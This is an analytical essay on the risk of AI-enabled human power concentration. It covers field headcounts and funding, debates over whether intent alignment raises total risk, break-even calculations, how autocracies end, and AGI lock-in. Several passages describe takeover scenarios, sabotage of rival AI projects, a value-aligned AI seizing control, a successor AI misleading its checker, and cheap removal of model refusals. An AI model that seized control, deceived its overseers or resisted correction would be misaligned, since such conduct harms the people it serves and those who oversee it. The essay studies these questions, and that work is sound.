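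Another objection is that prevention could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which each tries to do so before the others. Tighter government control of AI companies might stop a chief executive from taking over but make it easier for a president to do so. Because of these risks, Hadshar recommends work that a would-be ruler could not easily use, and discourages people with poor judgement on such matters from working on the problem.

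The other objections are that the future might still be all right under concentrated power, that power might stay distributed anyway, and that nobody could prevent its concentration. AI capabilities might level off before any developer gained a decisive lead, and voters, courts and existing elites would defend their own power. But if one developer suddenly had overwhelmingly powerful AI, everyone else might have to accept whatever that developer chose to do. As with alignment, extra work is most valuable between these extremes, where power could become concentrated but people could still prevent it.

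For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to bear the risk in mind but not to work on it directly, because there are few jobs and it has no measures that it would confidently direct large numbers of people towards. Yet it tells anyone well placed to work on the problem that this is probably their best option. This recommendation is narrower than one might expect given how few researchers work on the problem, and it doesn't imply that the average alignment researcher should change fields.

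### Counting people and money

In his May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, William MacAskill estimated that AI safety receives roughly ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work against AI-enabled human power concentration. He counted only the effective altruism and AI safety communities and adjusted for quality, so the estimate involves a good deal of personal judgement. He sees some of the recent interest in power concentration as a correction to that imbalance.

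Independent headcounts are roughly consistent with his range. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical tasks. If "a few dozen" means 24 to 48 people, there were about 23 to 46 people in AI safety for each one working on power concentration. Counting only technical researchers lowers this to about 12 to 25.

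These ratios are rough. The few dozen include people who work on the problem part time, while the larger number is in full-time equivalents, so a consistent count would show a wider gap. The larger number also includes some people who belong in the smaller one, such as eight at Forethought and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. The larger count relies on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a final intuitive guess. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it omitted dozens of organisations. Another argued from past revisions that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher.

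A newer survey, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), may improve on this. It contains notes by a contractor who spent several weeks that spring mapping the field for MATS, an AI safety organisation. The notes give no totals, but they show how hard it is to produce a reliable one. The contractor found the same funder in a senior position at four organisations. Another organisation helps young researchers work on many of the world's problems and devotes perhaps 10% to 25% of its effort to AI, so it would be wrong to count either all of its staff or none of them in the AI safety total.

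Alignment also has few people working on it in absolute terms. Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Power concentration can be much more neglected than alignment even though both fields are tiny compared with the AI industry.

Funding is harder to compare because the available figures for power concentration cover individual grant programmes, not a year's total spending. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public funding round, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* apparently describes the same round, which offered up to $4 million and supported 13 projects. The projects ranged from investigative journalism to tamper-resistant safeguards for openly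 released models, so only part of the money went to preventing takeovers.

Longview Philanthropy later offered more funding through its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026 and invited applications in twelve areas. Longview expected typical grants of between $100,000 and $2 million a year, so two grants at the top of that range could match the earlier programme in a single year. The September 2025 description of the field's funding is therefore out of date, and the funding imbalance may have narrowed.

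MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February. He asked participants where they would place a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Their combined ranking put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to respond were probably unrepresentative. Since the question was about where to place one more person, someone could think misaligned AI the greater danger and still rank it second because more people already work on it.

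### Who counts, and why so few

The ratios would be very different if they included everyone who studies military coups, enforces competition law or defends independent courts. Longview Philanthropy thinks some of this work is relevant, since many checks and balances apply with or without AI, and notes that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities. The Future of Life Institute discouraged proposals that only reinforced existing protections against concentrated power, but it funded an antitrust project and a review of surveillance laws, both focused on AI.

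General work on democracy deserves partial credit as work against AI-enabled power concentration. How much it deserves should depend on whether the safeguards it strengthens would still work after machines had replaced the people involved. Training officers to refuse illegal orders does little good once robots carry out the orders. A court that can make a ministry disclose its contracts would still be useful if the ministry ran on AI. Competition law could matter even more than it does now if it kept several companies near the frontier and so denied any one person exclusive access to the best systems.

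The same rule should apply to alignment. Companies employ many engineers to make AI products follow instructions, because customers will not pay for products that don't. If a constitutional lawyer counts partly towards preventing power concentration, some of those engineers should count partly towards alignment. A researcher who looks for hidden goals in models may be helping with both problems. Broadening the count only for power concentration would make the imbalance look smaller than it is.

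A field can also be small because its problem is hopeless, but the history of AI safety suggests caution about inferring this from a small headcount. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. Power concentration research is about that size today. AI safety has since grown, which shows that a tiny field can attract talented people and money, though not that it will solve its problem.

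A stronger reason to doubt that a newcomer would achieve much more in the smaller field is that people in a very new field may first have to find out what the tasks are. A staff member at the funder Coefficient Giving, commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on the problem by 2027, but expected "rough going for the first 50 people". Early researchers might produce few direct results but still do a lot of good by showing later ones what to try, provided there is enough time for others to follow them.

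Some of the obstacles are political. The people best able to concentrate power are already powerful, and they could remove safeguards that got in their way. Forethought replies that no one could remove every safeguard alone, and that some leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. Almost every powerful person would also lose if a rival took over, which gives them a reason to accept limits on everyone, including themselves. That reason weakens once one of them expects to win, so they would have to agree to any such limits while the outcome was still in doubt.

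## The dispute over whether intent-aligned AI lowers or raises total risk

People who prioritize misalignment and people who want more work on power concentration mostly agree that alignment research does some good, but disagree about whether other work would do more. A smaller group suspects that solving intent alignment could make the world more dangerous, because would-be dictators and terrorists could then rely on very powerful AI too.

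There are three arguments that intent alignment might raise total risk. It might bring dangerous capabilities sooner by making AI easier to sell. It might give whoever commands the AI more power than anyone else can check. Or it might give many rivals powerful AI to use against each other. A reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

### Making AI easier to sell

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence would be dangerous because of the power it confers, whether people or rogue machines hold it. Deep knowledge of nature tends to have both helpful and harmful uses. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce much of modern medicine and materials science, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen fears that AI will speed up science until someone finds a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most or all of humanity.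 Nobody knows of one today. He is describing an extreme version of Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which also covers expensive technologies that would destroy any civilisation that invented them.

A few people would probably use such a recipe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have mostly lacked.

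An aligned model might refuse to help people who want to cause harm. But the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to give far more help to someone making pandemic agents. Armies, intelligence agencies and open-source developers may also want models that refuse less. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding reality is a clear goal, while people keep disagreeing about which truths are too dangerous to share.

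Nielsen, who argues against building superintelligence at all, objects to alignment work because it brings superintelligence closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a way to align AI. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen expects this pattern to repeat, with each advance in alignment keeping a more powerful system acceptable to customers and governments, which will then pay for the next one.

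He also thinks companies will fund alignment whatever anyone else does, because they need it to sell their products. So he would rather people worked on things the market won't pay for, such as governance, defences against dangerous technologies, or a slowdown. He says many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

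Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that the world might end up with a singleton, a single superintelligence that dominates everything else. Its goals would then determine the future, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and one that is always likely to be well supplied. He added that alignment work has probably made a singleton less likely to arise, but has also probably made any that does arise come sooner. He admitted that the issue is very complicated.

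The claim that the market will supply alignment is weaker than Nielsen suggests. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but customers would not notice the hidden goals that MIRI fears until it was too late. Nielsen's advice is persuasive for research that makes chatbots more agreeable, but much less so for research that looks for hidden goals.

The claim about speed is harder to judge. ChatGPT shows that one alignment method helped one product succeed, but not how much later superintelligence would have arrived without it. If the method brought superintelligence forward by two years, the loss is whatever institutions would have done with that time. Nielsen concedes that fixing problems as they appear, the usual way of handling new technology, has worked for thousands of innovations, but he doubts that it will work when capabilities jump. Even experts can fail to foresee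 such a jump. Before the first atomic bomb exploded, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that it would never go off.

Nielsen uses fire to show that a tiny effort can cause enormous damage. In 2014, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. The example also supports his opponents, since people live with fire quite successfully. But they developed their defences over millennia, and Nielsen doubts that people would have nearly as long to develop defences against AI.

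### Giving operators decisive power

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, draws on Simon Friederich's 2023 point that a fully aligned AI will, by definition, reliably pursue its operators' exact goals, including malevolent ones. If the system is also far more capable than any human, its operators could have more power than any government today gets from nuclear weapons or mass surveillance.

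The people who control an intent-aligned AI might use it well at first, perhaps to end poverty or prevent pandemics. But power can change people, and someone else will eventually control the AI. Given enough time, the argument goes, some operator will use it for conquest or to set up a lasting dictatorship. A dictator might also become a figurehead for his own AI systems.

The argument relies on a difference in timing. Misalignment is mainly a danger during the transition to advanced AI, and most of that danger is past once developers know how to build obedient systems and have built them. The danger that operators will abuse these systems lasts as long as the systems do. If there were a 1% chance each year of catastrophic abuse by an operator, the chance over a century would be about 63%, far more than Shlegeris's 35% for AI takeover.

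Laws about who may use the AI offer limited protection. If an elected leader ignored them, an obedient system would not resist, and other people would have to stop him without comparable help.

The best reply is that the yearly risk could fall. Suppose it started at 1% and people halved it every decade, for example by dividing control of the systems among several institutions. The total risk would then never rise much above 18%. So a small yearly risk makes catastrophe almost inevitable only if people cannot keep reducing it. It is doubtful that they could, because the operators would have to give up some of their power.

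Someone who accepts the argument could try to avoid obedient AI. Developers would build systems that belong to no operator and work more like a constitutional court or an independent university. These systems would help people but resist anyone who tried to take control of them. They would need their own goals, however, and developers who got those goals wrong might create misaligned AI. An independent AI with good goals may well be safer than an obedient one, but developers would first need to know how to build it.

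Building obedient AI first and replacing it later may not work either. People who commanded obedient systems would have reason to obstruct the replacement, because it would take away their advantage, and the systems would make them much more able to obstruct it.

### Many commanders at once

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, fears a world in which many people command powerful AI. He expects the first such systems to follow orders, because this seems to him easier to achieve than value alignment and because people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole.

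The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building a rival system, a step often called a pivotal act. Herd thinks that if AI improves gradually, this owner would have no miraculous technology for doing so. The owner would have to sabotage other projects through their software and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

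More and more owners would then acquire AI systems able to improve themselves. Herd compares their situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, though all would be better off if nobody did. When people play such a game repeatedly, they can punish a betrayal in the next round, but here there might be no next round. An owner could order an AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and develop weapons until it was ready to strike. Decent owners would hesitate to give such an order, which would give ruthless ones an advantage.

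The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the annual risk would be about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. Real decisions would not be independent, because one owner's preparations might frighten others into striking first, or fear of retaliation might restrain them all. Herd thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He notes that nuclear deterrence has held so far, but with only nine nuclear-armed states.

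A commenter objected that if the first attack in Herd's scenario wins, a responsible owner could use the same capabilities to prevent rivals from appearing. If those capabilities are too weak for that, the attacker cannot keep his victory either, because someone else will build another AI. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve both purposes. But he answered that stopping rivals could be possible and still very bloody, so responsible people might delay until it became even bloodier, and the worst owner might act first.

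The discussion also changed his forecast. Two days after posting, he wrote that the first groups to control such AI would probably try to stop the others before the technology spread, even if that was risky. If they succeeded, the main danger would be what they chose to do next, rather than a war among many commanders.

An estimate of the harm that alignment might do should not count both the danger of war and the danger of monopoly in full, because a world that one operator dominates does not also have a hundred owners preparing to attack one another. The two dangers also call for opposite remedies, since limiting the number of powerful AI systems makes war less likely but monopoly more likely.

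Herd's scenario depends heavily on attackers having the advantage over defenders. That is plausible for biological weapons, because releasing a virus is easier than containing it, but much less obvious for every other kind of conflict. Each owner's superhuman AI could also warn him if attacking first would probably end in disaster for everyone, and suggest a deal that left all the owners better off. This would not help with an owner who cared more about ruling than about how much of the world survived.

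Herd hopes that the first people to discuss politics with a superhuman AI will be frightened into behaving well. They would declare a worldwide moratorium, win over other governments by sharing their AI's benefits, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible. They would then use their intent-aligned systems to work out value alignment, and hand control to a value-aligned AI before someone cruel could take it. On this plan, intent alignment is a useful step toward something safer, provided that the people who control the AI are willing to give up that control.

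### Yum's claim and Kirk-Giannini's test

Yum makes the most direct case that progress on alignment could be bad overall. His paper is about language agents, in which a large language model does most of the reasoning and text files record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary language. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had argued that such agents would be easier to align. As one reason, they cited an AI that learned to open chests in training, where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept hoarding keys. A language agent told to open chests could work out that it needed only a few keys.

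Yum accepts that language agents would be easier to align with people's intentions, but argues that this includes harmful intentions. More people would then build harmful systems, because terrorists, criminals and governments all have reasons to want them. A group planning a biological weapon might now hold back for fear that its AI would make a mistake. If its members could read the agent's plans in plain English, they might feel safe enough to go ahead.

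He doubts that developers could prevent this. They could limit language agents to responsible users, but hackers steal software, and dishonest people can pretend to be responsible until they gain access. Developers could also train the agents to refuse harmful requests, but users have repeatedly found ways around existing models' refusals.

Yum's main thesis is that language agents would increase the risk of malicious use. He calls the claim that they would do more harm than good "more speculative" and gives three reasons for it: some harms may be irreversible while no benefit guarantees humanity's survival, wrongdoers can deploy AI without waiting for regulators, and causing harm is generally easier than sustaining a benefit. Even then, he does not conclude that people should avoid language agents altogether.

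In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini takes Yum to be making a broader point about alignment. He replies that, to a first approximation, an alignment strategy is good for safety if a safe outcome is more likely with it than if AI research proceeded at its normal rate with no alignment strategy.

He finds two faults in Yum's case. Yum lists good and bad results of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and mass surveillance, and argues that the bad outweigh the good. But many of these results depend on general progress in computer vision and language models and would come about whether or not anyone solved alignment, so only the difference alignment makes to each should count. Yum's list of bad results also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, which an alignment strategy is supposed to make less likely.

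Yum argues that the failures of misaligned AI are often harmless, and gives examples such as a virtual assistant that talks unhelpfully about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a misalignment catastrophe are worried about capable agents pursuing goals nobody intended, not simple systems that malfunction.

A little notation makes clear what each side needs. Let M₀ be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe without the alignment strategy, and M₁ the probability with it. Let H₀ and H₁ be the corresponding probabilities of a human-directed catastrophe, meaning a human takeover or large-scale misuse. If no future contains both kinds of catastrophe, the probability of a safe outcome is 1 − M₀ − H₀ without the strategy and 1 − M₁ − H₁ with it. So:

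- Alignment is bad for safety overall, as Yum suspects, if H₁ − H₀ is greater than M₀ − M₁. It then adds more human-directed risk than it removes misalignment risk.
- Alignment is good for safety overall if H₁ − H₀ is less than M₀ − M₁.

Kirk-Giannini answers Yum by showing that Yum has given too little reason to believe the first statement. He does not need to prove the second. Yum gives plausible reasons to think that H₁ is greater than H₀, but he never estimates the difference or compares it with the fall in M. Kirk-Giannini doesn't estimate either quantity, so Yum could still be right.

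His assumption that AI research would otherwise proceed at its normal rate also does not address Nielsen's objection. If alignment makes AI more profitable, it speeds up research. If companies could not sell powerful unaligned systems, they might build them later or not at all, which would make M₀ smaller than it first appears. A fair comparison has to allow for this. It should also match the decision at hand, since a researcher choosing a career can only affect whether the world has slightly more alignment research, not whether it has any alignment strategy.

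Yum and Kirk-Giannini both treat alignment as something researchers either achieve or don't, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider different techniques separately. They regard misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence) and the misuse of aligned AGI as catastrophic risks that are in tension. They argue that, in principle, AI could be aligned without making misuse more likely, but they think that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly do make it more likely. To limit the danger from aligned systems, they recommend making safeguards harder to defeat, developing methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance. Their view supports Yum's claim that alignment raises human-directed risk, at least for many current techniques, but it does not imply that this increase outweighs the reduction in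 misalignment risk.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers can illustrate how large that increase would have to be. Suppose the chance of a misaligned takeover is 20% and the chance of a human-directed catastrophe is 8%. Successful alignment research then halves the chance of a misaligned takeover to 10%, but it also makes AI more useful to would-be dictators and terrorists.

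If both kinds of catastrophe destroy equal value and neither is recoverable, the alignment success leaves total risk unchanged when it raises human-directed risk from 8% to 18%. Total risk would be four percentage points lower if human-directed risk rose only to 14%, and four points higher if it rose to 22%.

Human-directed risk would reach 18% only if humans became twice as likely to cause a catastrophe in the futures where they keep control. Before the success, humans kept control in 80% of possible futures and caused a catastrophe in a tenth of those, which gives the original 8%. Afterwards, they keep control in 90% of futures and would have to cause a catastrophe in a fifth of those to reach 18%. If that share stayed at a tenth, human-directed risk would still rise to 9%, because humans would control more futures, but total risk would fall from 28% to 19%.

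If people would recover from half of all human-directed catastrophes and from no misaligned takeovers, each extra point of human-directed risk would add only half a point of permanent loss. The break-even increase would then double to 20 points, with human-directed risk rising from 8% to 28%. With no recovery from misaligned takeovers, the break-even increase equals the reduction in misalignment risk divided by the share of human-directed catastrophes that would be permanent. Counting recovery only from human-directed catastrophes therefore makes alignment look better. If people were equally likely to recover from both kinds of catastrophe, the break-even increase would be 10 points again.

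This calculation assumes that alignment does not affect the chance of recovery, but a dictator with dependable AI may be harder to remove than one with unreliable AI. Suppose alignment success raises the risk of human-directed catastrophe from 8% to 16% and lowers the share of those catastrophes from which people recover from half to a tenth. The risk of a permanent loss caused by humans would then rise from 4% to 14.4%. That increase of 10.4 percentage points is slightly more than the 10 points saved by preventing misaligned takeovers. If recovery were ignored, the same success would appear to lower total risk by 2 points.

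Dictatorships have usually ended, but the effect of a recovery discount depends on whether people could still remove rulers who had dependable AI. If they could, the discount favours alignment. If they could remove only rulers without it, the discount could count against alignment. Whether people could undo misuse, such as a released virus, is a separate question, which a single discount for all human-directed catastrophes would obscure.

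### Whether obedient AI is easier to correct

Recoverability also affects which kind of alignment people should aim for. A value-aligned AI might refuse to serve a dictator, which would seem to avoid the main danger of intent alignment. But a reader of Herd's post argued that value alignment has a worse fault, because nobody could reverse it. A very powerful AI with the wrong values might keep acting on them whatever anyone said, while an obedient AI following a bad policy would change course when its operators gave it new orders.

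One reader thought mistakes were very likely. Nobody foresaw that the Industrial Revolution would change the climate, and superintelligence would probably have side effects as hard to predict. People also disagree about which values are right. An AI that set out to create as much happiness as possible might conclude that artificial minds produce it more efficiently than humans, and replace everyone. The reader therefore wanted humans to be able to reverse any alignment plan, and was somewhat more hopeful about obedient AI under, for instance, a United Nations commission.

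A powerful value-aligned AI might also have reason to take control immediately. Many people would disagree with its values, however carefully developers had chosen them, and those people could stop the AI from acting on its values as long as they held power.

The difficulty with this argument is that a system needs some values to resist misuse. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb is already putting something above the user's wishes. Simple refusals may be enough while harmful requests are easy to recognise, but such requests will become harder to recognise as AI takes on more work. Suppose a general asks an AI to plan the movement of troops into the capital for an emergency exercise. To tell an exercise from a coup, the AI would have to weigh evidence about the general's motives, understand the constitution and give it priority over his orders. Training the AI to do this reliably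 would shape its values more and more deeply. At some point that would become dangerous unless researchers had learned how to teach an AI good values.

Another reader of Herd's post suggested a compromise, an "artificial conscience" modelled on a good and wise person's. Developers would test it extensively before giving it to any AI that acted in the world. Ideally, the AI would let people shut it down, even if they could no longer change its values. That would limit the damage from a mistake, though people who had come to depend on the system might lose a great deal by switching it off.

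AI companies face the same choice when they write a model's constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. They can rank the people whose instructions the model should follow, which is comparatively easy to check and keeps humans in charge. But a ranking gives little protection when the person at the top is planning a crime, and adding a list of forbidden actions helps only with crimes the company thought of. Companies can instead ask the model to consider how its actions would affect other people and use its own judgement. This covers cases nobody foresaw, but it makes everyone depend on that judgement being sound.

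Human institutions suggest that a model can have values and also accept correction, though some people think an agent does not really hold values that it lets others overrule. A civil servant may refuse to forge election results and still hand over her keys when the minister dismisses her. An AI could likewise refuse to take part in a coup without resisting shutdown or retraining.

An official who refuses to forge election results protects the election only if the minister cannot easily find someone else to do it. The minister might have to dismiss many officials first, and some of them would talk to journalists. Someone who controlled the training of an AI could remove its objections and then give the same order to every copy. Esvelt's experiment suggests that removing a model's objections can be cheap when its weights are publicly available.

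The argument that obedient AI is easier to correct therefore depends on who can correct it. If an elected government found that its AI systems were carrying out a disastrous policy, it could order them to stop, and voters could replace a government that refused. After a coup, the AI would be just as easy to redirect, but only the usurper could give the order.

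## Whether AI-backed human rule could be undone

Recovery from a human takeover depends on whether anyone could remove the usurper or change his mind. Political scientists' counts of how past autocracies ended are a reasonable place to start, because advanced AI would block some of those endings much more easily than others.

### How autocracies have ended

A regime may survive the fall of its dictator, and when a regime does fall, another autocracy often follows. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) describes three cases with different outcomes. After extremists assassinated Egypt's Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Protesters drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, and clerics then built a new autocracy. After protests forced Tunisia's Zine Ben Ali to flee in 2011, soldiers and civilians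 who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

"Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions" covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. The average leader lasted about seven years before being ousted, and the average regime lasted about twice as long. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

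Some kinds of autocracy last much longer than others. Military regimes failed at a rate of about 13% a year, at which half would fall within five years. Monarchies failed at about 2% a year, so half would last at least 34 years. In personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, the leader and the regime tend to fall together. A usurper who ruled through AI would probably most resemble a personalist dictator, and Geddes and colleagues have preliminary evidence that countries are less likely to become democratic after a personalist dictatorship.

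These durations depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, catalogued more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds and counted a regime as ended after smaller rule changes than Geddes and colleagues did. Geddes and colleagues count a single Iranian regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and Geddes and colleagues count 487.

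On either count, countries have had many chances to escape authoritarian rule. Suppose a regime lasts 14 years on average and each breakdown has a 45% chance of leading to democracy. Five breakdowns in a row would take about 70 years and give a 95% chance of at least one democratic period, if the outcomes were independent. So a country's long-run prospects could be good even though any one breakdown would probably not lead to democracy. Much of the danger from AI is that it could stop regimes from breaking down.

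### Death and succession

*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of non-monarchic autocracies who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, revolts ousted 24% and coups ousted 10%. Among personalist leaders who had ruled that long, death accounted for 40% of exits, and for half among those aged 65 or older.

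This seems to support Hutchinson's observation that dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but regimes have usually outlived their dictators. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when dictators left office in other ways. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor therefore saw little hope that the advanced age of a fifth of the world's dictators would lead to democracy.

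A year is a short test, however, because a successor may keep the same ministers and police for a decade and then change direction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that death limits how long a regime's values last, because even firmly held values shift over generations as new people replace old ones. He thinks technology could remove that limit. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Nobody can do this today, but MacAskill expects that AI able to speed up science dramatically could make it possible, or could stop biological ageing.

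An AI successor might come sooner, and it would solve an old problem for dictators. Most avoid naming an heir, because an heir can gather supporters and take over early. Mubarak's plan to hand power to his son helped provoke unrest among Egypt's elite before his fall, and Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan did choose a successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who forced him out of his last post in 2022 and arrested his allies. An AI trained to carry on the ruler's policies would have no ambitions of its own if the training worked, but if the training failed, a misaligned AI would take power after the ruler's death.

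Longer life or a dependable successor would also remove a weakness that rulers face before they die. Smith (2023) discusses how the belief that a leader's health is declining may raise the risk of a coup or a revolt. This may be because supporters start looking for their next patron, which they would have much less reason to do if they expected the current one to live for centuries.

### Insiders and crowds

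Coups were one of the two most common ways regimes ended in the two centuries that Djuve and colleagues studied, but they mainly threaten newer rulers. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that the longer a dictator stays in office, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him.

Automated soldiers would reduce the number of people able to stage a coup, but at first they might give more power to each person who remained. If three officials had to approve every order to a robot army, any one of them could stop it from acting. They would keep that power only while the ruler needed their approval, and he would have a strong reason to end that need. A coup would therefore become harder as he automated the army, but it would become impossible only if he gained sole command and no one else could repair, reprogram or hack the machines.

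Popular revolts also depend on insiders. In *Going, going, gone?*, Gleditsch, Olar and Radean distinguish two ways protest threatens a leader. Citizens who stop complying make the country harder to govern, and their protests make members of the ruling coalition more likely to defect. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz add that people often protest when they can see the elite dividing, and that security forces often decide the outcome by refusing to protect the leader. In the cases most like Putin's Russia, the elite commonly agreed about using repression where leaders died in office.

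Automation would weaken both of these threats, because machines would do the work and the fighting. An older analysis, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that after the Cold War, protest became a more common way for autocrats to lose power, while coups became rarer. But those protesters still faced human soldiers, so the trend is a poor guide to what would happen to a ruler who had replaced soldiers with machines.

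The possibility of revolt can also lead to reform. In the theory Smith discusses, a leader who mainly fears revolution brings more people into the coalition that keeps him in power, which makes the country more democratic. A leader who mainly fears a coup shrinks the coalition instead. If AI protected a ruler from crowds before it protected him from his colleagues, he would have an incentive to make the regime narrower and harsher.

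Surveillance and censorship would help him too. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that the lack of an alternative leader may be the most important reason for Putin's survival, because people who dislike his rule have nobody to rally around. A ruler whose AI could read every message might identify such a leader before she had many followers. AI censorship could also hide the extent of discontent, so that millions of people who would welcome change believed they were nearly alone.

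However, controlling information can also harm the ruler. Long-serving dictators often surround themselves with flatterers, lose touch with the public and make serious mistakes. An AI adviser that gave honest answers would prevent some of those mistakes, but a dictator might dislike its answers and have it retrained to agree with him.

AI could make the ruler much richer, though. Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow growth predict regime breakdown, and that poverty is especially closely related to popular uprisings. These findings are correlations, and none of the datasets extends beyond 2019 or includes a government that could do without human soldiers and officials. The findings are good evidence about which supports mattered to past rulers, but very indirect evidence about how a regime would fare after replacing those supports with machines.

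### Foreign defeat and voluntary change

Foreign armies have seldom removed long-serving dictators since the Cold War, though the United States and its allies did so in Iraq. Civil wars removed 13% of the personalist leaders who had lasted at least twenty years. Better control at home would not protect a ruler from a stronger enemy abroad. Whether a foreign army could remove an AI-backed ruler depends on whether any foreign power still has comparable AI and weapons.

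In Djuve and colleagues' history, the other very common way for a regime to end is that the people in power transform it themselves. This category includes presidents who make themselves dictators as well as autocrats who liberalise. Even a ruler whom nobody could overthrow could choose to liberalise.

A ruler might be afraid to step down. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators faced exile, prison or death after losing office. When the regime fell with the dictator, only 16% escaped those fates if a new autocracy followed, and 36% if a democracy did. AI might make stepping down safer. MacAskill suggests that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. A dictator who wanted to leave might use the same method with his opponents to guarantee himself a safe retirement, which would make a negotiated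 exit easier.

### How a ruler could preserve his goals

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, sets out the main argument that advanced AI could let a regime keep control for a million years rather than a few decades. The paper defines a feature of society as locked in when its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain than before. A regime's basic values can therefore remain locked in even if it replaces its officials and rewrites most of its laws.

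MacAskill summarises the argument using the example of a single dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It would first build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. If the builders got the goal wrong, the AGI might keep control but use it for something the ruler never wanted. The plan could also fail in a milder way, because no constitution covers every case. The AGI would have to interpret it, and a long series of reasonable interpretations could lead far from its intended meaning.

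The power would then have to make the AGI able to enforce the constitution. Every military and police robot would obey it, and the AGI would watch for anyone trying to build disloyal machines. The work would be most vulnerable before it was finished, while people who stood to lose from it still had official positions and passwords. An engineer could also secretly make some of the robots loyal to himself. Enforcement would have to cover nearly everything, because one hidden laboratory might be able to produce a rival AI.

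Keeping copies of the AGI in several places would protect it against fire, war and sabotage. This is the easiest step, since people already copy software cheaply and exactly. But a thief or dissident could alter a copy, so the robots would need a reliable test to tell genuine copies from forgeries, and whoever controlled that test could control the regime.

Finally, the regime would guard against gradual shifts in its AI systems' goals, which might change over the centuries as the systems learn from their work. It could periodically restart the original AGI and have it check whether its successors still pursued the original aims. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. This check could fail, because the original AGI might have to judge systems far more capable than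 itself, and a successor whose goals had changed would have reason to mislead it.

Building and checking depend on progress in alignment, while enforcement depends more on politics, because somebody has to gain control of nearly all the machines before anyone else can object. People who want to prevent lock-in will probably have more success while somebody is still trying to gain that control than afterward.

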